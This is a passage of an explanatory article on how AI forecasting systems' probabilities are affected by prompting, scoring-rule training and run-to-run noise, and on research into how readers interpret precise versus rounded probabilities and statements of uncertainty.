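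If the effect is real, granularity can't be the main cause, because the worsening was about 13 times the loss expected from rounding every forecast to the nearest 10 points. The instruction must have changed the model's judgement as well as the last digit of its forecasts. For example, the average forecast rose from 45.3% to 47.9%, while the spread hardly changed.

The study also couldn't have detected a benefit from finer figures alone. Its standard error for this comparison was about 0.005, so an effect had to be about 0.015 for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if the basic prompt had produced only multiples of ten and the new prompt had added perfectly informative digits, the gain would have been about 0.0008.

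None of the other instructions did much better. The best one, which told models to reason about frequencies, improved the score by 0.014, but that wasn't significant after correction either. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose, evaluate and select an answer worsened it by 0.033. Both of these effects were clearly significant. In a second experiment, with combined prompts and two early reasoning models, no prompt reliably helped.

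### Training on different scoring rules

Training changes forecasts more than prompting does. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, then tested it on 965 others. For each question, the model read summaries of news published before a cut-off date and gave a probability. Its reward depended only on that probability and the actual outcome.

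The researchers trained five versions, each with a different proper score as the reward. One used the log score and another used the Brier score. A third used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The other two used beta scores, which can give more weight to errors in a chosen part of the scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

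All five scores reward honesty, so in theory they should lead to the same forecasts. But training is limited, and each score corrects some errors more strongly than others. The researchers divided each version's improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. The last three columns give a statistical model's estimate of each part's contribution, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A minus sign means the version got worse in that respect.

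| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
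| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Correcting the overall level of the forecasts produced the largest gain for four of the five versions, and it doesn't require finer distinctions between questions. Rounding to the nearest 10 points would cause a loss of about 0.4% on the same scale.

The log and Brier versions had almost the same score, the log version because it was less noisy and the Brier version because it had more information. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds for each, the average AUROC was identical, at 0.7395, and the log version had a slightly better average Brier score. The difference in information and noise persisted, which makes it the more reliable finding, though it comes from one model and one set of questions.

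More information gives the model more differences between questions to report, which can make extra confidence levels useful, while less noise makes each reported difference more trustworthy. The study didn't round the forecasts, so it doesn't show which version would lose more if the last digit of its forecasts were dropped.

### Variation between runs

A model can give a different probability each time it gets the same question and the same news. Turtel and colleagues ran every question five times and scored both the individual forecasts and the median of the five. How much better the median scored can be used to estimate how much the forecasts varied.

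The arithmetic is simplest for the mean. If *K* runs give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, with mean *p̄*, and the outcome is *y*, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the average score of the individual runs, and the last term is the variance of their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by exactly that variance, whether or not the event happens. For example, if five runs give 55%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 75%, their mean is 64%, and using it instead of a randomly chosen run lowers the Brier score by 0.0054 on average.

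A median removes slightly less noise than a mean, and the estimates below account for this. They assume that variation between runs is roughly normally distributed.

| Reward | Average single run | Median of five | Improvement | Estimated noise per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 | 10 points |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 | 6 points |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 | 7 points |
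| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 0.0032 | 7 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 0.0032 | 7 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 0.0030 | 6 points |

Noise of 10 points raises the Brier score by about 0.010, which is 12 times the estimated increase from rounding to the nearest 10. For the trained versions, the ratio is between four and seven. A forecast of 68% from one run of these models could easily be 61% or 75% in the next.

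The median helped by discarding stray answers. This improvement also didn't come from extra digits, because the median of five forecasts is always one of the five and so can't be more finely graded than they are.

Averaging runs can add useful gradations. In the example above, every run gave a multiple of five, but their mean was 64%. The final digit reflects how the runs were distributed, which no single run could show. Averaging also makes rounding within runs less harmful, because with 6 or 7 points of noise, the rounding errors in different runs are nearly independent, except close to 0% and 100%. If eight runs are each rounded to the nearest 10 and their mean is left unrounded, the rounding loss falls from about 0.0008 to 0.0001.

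Forecasting systems already combine several forecasts to reduce noise. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI's ForecastBench entry averaged eight, which removes seven eighths of the loss from independent noise. With noise of 6.5 percentage points, that loss would fall from 0.0042 to 0.0005. Metaculus's in-house bots each combine five forecasts.

Averaging runs can't remove errors that they all share. Combining different systems reduces those errors more, but only if the systems make different mistakes and are similarly skilled. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

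Forecasts also vary with the wording of the prompt. Across the prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tried, the average forecast on the same set of questions ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%. Some individual forecasts must have moved at least that much, and probably more, because increases and decreases partly cancel in an average. A shift of 5 points away from a calibrated forecast adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, three times the estimated loss from rounding to the nearest 10. Averaging runs of one prompt doesn't remove this error, but averaging over several reasonable wordings can reduce it.

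### Calibration and discrimination without research

The top systems on ForecastBench and Metaculus search for news and often combine several models. A chatbot answering from memory forecasts much worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without giving them news or market prices.

On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than this baseline, at 0.234, and the larger did about as well as it, at 0.210. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. All six models are now well behind the best available.

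Li and colleagues treat these questions as new to the Claude models, but this is clearly true only of Opus 4.1. The training data of the other three extends past June 2025, and about 480 of the 1,152 questions answered by Sonnet 4.6 resolved before its training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 gained no visible advantage from this.

The researchers split the Brier score into calibration and resolution only for Opus. On the later questions, its resolution was 0.034 and its miscalibration penalty was 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. That penalty is roughly 14 times the loss expected from rounding calibrated forecasts to the nearest 10 points, so recalibrating Opus would improve its score far more than adding digits could.

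Opus's resolution was also low. Perfect foresight would have given a resolution of 0.215, equal to the base-rate score, and Opus achieved 16% of that. Perfect foresight about real events is unrealistic, but recalibration alone would only have lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from knowing more about each question.

Averaging the answers of several Claude models might not help much, because the models tended to make large errors on the same questions. Their squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, compared with 0.53 on older ones. Close agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence that their shared figure is precise.

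### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Small differences in percentage points can matter most near 0% or 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports forecasts from the commercial systems FutureSearch and Preseen on two long-range questions. They gave 7% and 8.8% for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 1% and 2.2% for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres.

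The second pair is closer in percentage points, but one probability is more than twice the other. If the lower figure is right in each case, giving the higher one adds 0.0003 to the expected Brier score on infections and 0.0001 on the treaty. Under the log score, the expected loss is smaller on infections (0.002) than on the treaty (0.004). Nobody will know for years whether either event happens, and even then two outcomes couldn't show which system had the better probabilities.

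No published study appears to have tested whether AI systems can separate 1% from 4%. If the two figures are accurate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly 420 independent questions at each. About four of the events given 1% would happen, and about 17 of those given 4%. Separating 1% from 2% with the same chance of detection would take about 2,300 questions at each figure.

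One Metaculus season has too few questions for a bot to supply this much data. The spring tournament had about 166 yes-or-no questions. Even if a bot gave 1% on a tenth of them and 4% on another tenth, it would need about 25 such tournaments to make 420 forecasts at each probability.

Researchers could use fewer questions if they combined all forecasts below 5% with those above 95%, counting 98% for an event as 2% against it. If these forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread, about 900 questions are enough to show that events given higher probabilities happen more often. ForecastBench probably has that many for some systems, since about half of its roughly 3,000 resolved market questions had prices in these ranges. But a system that sees the price could pass the test by repeating it. The organisers' baseline models also make forecasts without seeing the price. Those forecasts would make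 a fairer test, but their median score was barely better than that of always answering 50%.

The evidence suggests that many AI forecasters are weak at probabilities near 0% and 100%. Dominus found that the average entry did worst relative to the market price on questions where that price was close to 0% or 100%. Its Brier score relative to the price was 0.035 worse on these questions than on the least certain ones. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013. The strongest systems seem to handle near-certain events better, but this comparison doesn't show that they can tell one small probability from another.

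Extreme forecasts improve a forecaster's score only if they are right often enough. Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's decision in September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and an AI system fell below 90% before catching up. The Fed cut rates. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.1536 when it doesn't. The move therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 96% of the time, which one correct forecast can't establish.

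The benefit of fine gradations also depends on the scoring rule. If half of a group of events have a 1% chance and half have a 4% chance, forecasting 2.5% for all of them worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0002 but the expected log score by about 0.005. The log score loss is roughly half a point on the Metaculus scale, nearly twice the gap between the bots and the professionals in the summer.

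## Studies of how readers take precise numbers

An AI system's forecast of 63% can mislead readers even if it is the system's best single estimate, because they may think the system knows the probability to within a point or so. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2007 US intelligence estimate that avoided percentages for this reason: "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor than we intend". Even when the last digit is informative, readers can come away thinking the forecaster is more certain than it is.

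### Why an exact figure suggests exact knowledge

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to give only as much information as the listener needs and to have evidence for what they say. A listener who hears "63%" would so infer that the speaker had a reason not to say 60%. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon winner's time, one to the minute and one to the hundredth of a second. The hundredths give no information about the other runners, but 82% thought the more exact report was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind.

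Listeners allow round numbers more leeway than precise ones. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that people usually accept "50" when the true figure is 52, but can find "52" misleading when the true figure is 50.

Readers have some reason to infer knowledge from precision when the speaker is human. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. Precision also carried information that people's own confidence ratings didn't. This link may not hold for an AI system. If a developer instructs a model to avoid round numbers, the model may write "63%" with no better evidence than it had when it wrote "60%".

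### Experiments on precise advice

In 2014, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published two experiments on precision as a cue to confidence. In the first, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates judged how confident other people had been in their answers to ten questions. They rated people who gave precise answers like "2,611 miles" as more confident than those who gave round ones like "2,600 miles".

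In the second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products after seeing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", then chose which of the people who had made the suggestions would advise them in later rounds. They preferred the advisers who had given precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* adds that participants also incorporated the precise advice into their own judgements. Neither account gives effect sizes, and the figures were distances and prices, not probabilities.

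A later preregistered study of 195 people, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (2020), tested whether very precise advice might backfire. It didn't, but people didn't use the advice much more when it was more precise.

Zhang and Schwarz found a larger effect, which depended on where the number came from. They asked 112 people to estimate what a retailer pays for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from the retailer, estimates averaged $8.20 below the round price and $4.70 below the precise one, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. When the price came from a computer program, the gaps were $7.60 and $8.10 respectively, a negligible difference. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that precision influences people only when they think someone chose it in order to communicate.

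The result for that program doesn't show that a chatbot's "63%" would do little harm, because readers may treat the two differently. People were told that the program was averaging prices from three shops, which gave them an obvious reason for the odd cents, so the experiment changed what the number meant as well as who supplied it. A chatbot also replies in conversation, and Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to perceive language models as human. Some marketing experiments have found that people rate information from AI more highly when it is precise.

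Decimals can also reduce trust. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found a calculator's estimates more believable, and remembered them better, when they were whole numbers than when they had decimals. That is a reason to write "63%" rather than "63.4%", but the study doesn't compare 63% with 60%.

In their second experiment, Zhang and Schwarz told people that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The average guess for the player ranked eighth was 41.0% after the round figure and 47.3% after the precise one. For the player ranked 108th, precision made no reliable difference. People seem to use the last digit when the question is close enough for it to matter. With a probability, the readers most likely to be swayed would be those whose threshold for acting is near the forecast,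 who are also the ones a misleading digit can harm.

### Numbers and words in national security decisions

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the worry about false rigour on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and about 3,000 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Half saw probabilities as percentages and half as phrases from a seven-term list. All participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

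People who saw numbers were less ready to act and more interested in learning more, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Online participants' support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers. Among 208 officials who read all three proposals, the average difference was only 0.10 points and could easily be due to chance. Among another 199 officials, who read only the hostage proposal, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised average support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11, both differences of nearly half a standard deviation.

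Participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when they saw numbers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The numbers themselves may not explain the greater caution, because the two versions probably conveyed different probabilities. Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase to a percentage near the middle of its range on the list, but the 1990 review of earlier studies found that people usually read several of those phrases differently.

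| Claim in the hostage proposal | Phrase | Percentage shown | Usual reading of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the rescue will succeed | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers will be hurt or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians will be hurt or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

If the phrases are read in the usual way, the mission had a 59% chance of success in the version with phrases and 52% in the version with numbers, where the risk to civilians was also more than twice as high. Those differences alone might make people more cautious about the version with numbers. Participants who saw phrases also saw the seven terms listed in order, which may have brought their readings closer to the percentages. But if a gap remained, it could also have hidden some of the effect of false rigour, since the worse odds would have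 made people less willing to act while the apparent rigour made them more willing.

The experiment is evidence against the claim that percentages generally make officials rash. It is much weaker evidence about figures like "63%", because every percentage it used was a multiple of five and so sounded approximate. Both versions also included a warning, which a chatbot's bare "63%" lacks, that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information.

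### Numbers and the people who write them

The second experiment found that using numbers caused a problem for the people making the estimates. Participants judged the probability of 35 statements about world affairs, 30 of which were already true or false, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from the seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues then sorted the percentages into the phrases' ranges and gave every answer in a range the same value, so participants couldn't score better by giving more precise percentages.

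Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who answered in phrases, and for online participants the gap was 11%. Other ways of assigning numerical values to the phrases reduced the gaps to between 4% and 11%. People who answered in percentages scored worse because they were overconfident. Their answers were more extreme, with officials' percentages averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for phrases. Participants with above-median accuracy did about equally well in either format.

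Having only phrases to choose from therefore changed people's judgements, an effect the tournament research couldn't test. The benefit of less extreme answers could outweigh the lost detail, since rounding to the official phrases reduced the average tournament forecaster's accuracy so little. The tournament questions were different, though, and training may remove the problem. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved judgements of uncertainty in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

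### Displays of AI confidence

Evidence about how people respond to an AI system's stated confidence is less specific. A 2024 review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, left it to future research to determine how best to display an AI adviser's confidence, for example as a range or as a rating from low to high. Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) take up part of this question in *Believing the Machine*. In their first experiment, they vary the framing and format of an AI system's confidence. In the second, they vary how much the system elaborates, and in the third, they examine accuracy together with confidence. They measure trust through surveys and physical responses.

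Those comparisons concern format and framing, and their listed variables don't include the size of the steps between figures. A direct test would show people the same forecasts either rounded (60%) or unrounded (63%), with and without a statement of reliability, and record how far they moved towards the AI system's figure and how accurate their final judgements were. Measuring trust alone wouldn't be enough, because a display that increases trust improves decisions only if that trust is warranted.

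Ordinary use may not correct misplaced trust either. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, whereas trust in speakers who hedge lasts better. But listeners can only make that correction once they learn the outcome, and someone who asks a chatbot about an event in 2040 won't learn it for years.

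### Uncertainty about the event and about the estimate

A probability describes uncertainty about an event, but it doesn't show how far the forecaster would revise it after more research. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis contrasts two forecasts of 50%. Research would hardly change the forecast that a coin will land heads. But if the question is whether it is currently before noon in a place Lewis has never heard of, a few seconds of searching would move the forecast close to 0% or 100%.

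The difference doesn't affect a reader who has to act at once on a single forecast, but it matters a great deal to one who can wait. Suppose an organiser has a 63% forecast of a storm and would lose $1,000 by cancelling an event when no storm comes or by going ahead when one does. At 63%, the organiser should cancel. If another hour of research would move the forecast to either 60% or 66%, the organiser would still cancel, so the research is worth nothing. If the research were equally likely to move the forecast to 43% or 83%, the organiser would go ahead half the time. Going ahead at 43% has an expected loss of $430, which is $140 less than cancelling, so the research is worth $70 on average.

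Resilience also has a simple relation to the Brier score. If the forecaster is calibrated, the average squared revision equals the expected improvement in the score:

$$E[(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})^2] = p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}}) - E[p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})]$$

Revisions of 20 points improve the expected score by 0.04, and revisions of 3 points improve it by 0.0009. The revisions must also average zero, because a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast should have raised it already.

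Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, tested whether readers use this kind of information. They distinguish between the reliability of the evidence behind an estimate, the range of reasonable opinion about it, and its responsiveness to new information, which is the opposite of resilience. The search for Osama bin Laden shows why responsiveness matters. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked for more intelligence on the suspected hideout. By the following spring, the analysts were still uncertain but had run out of ways to learn more, so waiting had become much less worthwhile.

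In the experiment, 223 national security officials read short proposals that gave a probability and a statement about each kind of confidence. Some read that the analysts' assessment could change substantially with further investigation, and others that it probably wouldn't. When the analysts largely agreed, saying that the assessment could change raised average support for waiting from 4.31 to 5.19 on a seven-point scale. When the analysts disagreed, support was high either way, at 5.32 and 5.01. So readers can use a statement about resilience sensibly, at least when it is in words and next to the probability. The experiment didn't test numerical statements such as "this would probably move by 20 points".

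An AI system's stated confidence can change when it answers the same question again or when it receives new evidence. If a model gives 56% in one run and 70% in the next, averaging over runs can reduce that noise. Even a model that gives 63% every time may move to 83% after reading one more news report. A developer can measure the variation between runs by repeating the question. A statement about how far new evidence would move the answer is itself a forecast and may be wrong, but Lewis points out that forecasters can keep a record of such statements and check their calibration.

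### Four reports of one forecast

The table compares four ways of reporting a calibrated forecast of 63%. The third column shows how much the expected Brier score worsens if the reader adopts the figure in the second column.

| Report | Figure the reader adopts | Added Brier loss | What the reader is likely to infer about the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 67.5% with the ODNI list, 69% on the usual reading | 0.0020 or 0.0036 | It is vague |
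| "60%" | 60% | 0.0009 | It is approximate |
| "63%" | 63% | 0 | It is exact |
| "63%, but another hour of research would probably move this by 20 points" | 63% | 0 | It is the best guess so far and could change a lot |

The bare "63%" looks best on the Brier score only if the reader adopts it unchanged. Many readers combine it with their own estimate. Suppose a reader's own estimate is 45%, and both estimates have independent errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best combination weights them equally, giving 54%. If the reader takes "63%" to mean that the AI system's errors have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reader will give it 92% of the weight and arrive at 61.5%. On average, this misplaced trust adds 0.0035 to the Brier score, nearly four times as much as adopting 60% instead of 63%.

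If "60%" led the same reader to give the two estimates equal weight, the rounding would add only about 0.0002. Readers can therefore reach a more accurate estimate when they are given the rounded figure. This advantage depends on how much more people trust "63%" than "60%", and the experiments on advice suggest that the effect may often be smaller than in this example.

The fourth report avoids the trade-off if readers interpret it properly. It gives the best estimate with a warning against relying on it too heavily, and unlike the other three, it shows whether waiting would help. Lewis argues that if a decision depends on the difference between 12% and 10%, that is a reason to improve the estimate, not a reason to dismiss the decision as too fragile to take seriously. If the estimate can't be improved, the unrounded figure is still the better basis for acting.

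### When readers skip the qualification

Lewis's proposal works only if the second half of the sentence reaches the reader. People skim, and someone passing on a forecast may repeat only the "63%". A round number suggests that it is approximate even when repeated alone. It may also be easier to use. In a preregistered experiment with news stories, *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* found that people who read round numbers were later better at approximating the true values than people who read precise ones. The experiment covered numbers in general, so the result may not apply fully to percentages.

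A range makes the uncertainty in an estimate harder to miss. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes Budescu and Wallsten's principle that an estimate should be as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows. Forecasters may lose credibility if they give an exact figure for something nobody can calculate, but can preserve it by giving a range such as 60–80%. Experiments by van der Bles and others suggest that readers notice numerical statements of uncertainty. According to the LessWrong post *Paper summary*, which discusses these experiments, such statements make people less confident in the number, as they should.

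The range should be centred on the best estimate. A reader who takes the middle of "60–80%" will use 70%. If the forecaster's estimate was 63%, that adds 0.0049 to the expected Brier score, over five times as much as rounding to 60% would. A range of 55–70% would add almost nothing, because its midpoint is 62.5%. The forecaster should also explain what the range covers, such as where the estimate would probably end up after another day's research, because a single event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't fall inside the range.

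"Around 60%" is a shorter option. In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) imagine someone who thinks that about 70 people came to a party but can't rule out anything from 40 to 100. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but hides which numbers are most likely, and "between 60 and 80" may be false. "Around 70" conveys that 70 is the likeliest number and that nearby numbers are likelier than distant ones, without setting firm limits. Lewis objects that words like "roughly" don't show how large the error might be, which is a good reason to prefer stating its possible size when the decision is important and the reader will understand it.

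Lewis accepts that this much detail is often unnecessary. Someone going into town can say they will be back in about a quarter of an hour, instead of predicting 13 minutes and adding that an hour's thought would change the estimate by three minutes. Many questions people ask a chatbot are similar, and "about 60%" is enough for those.
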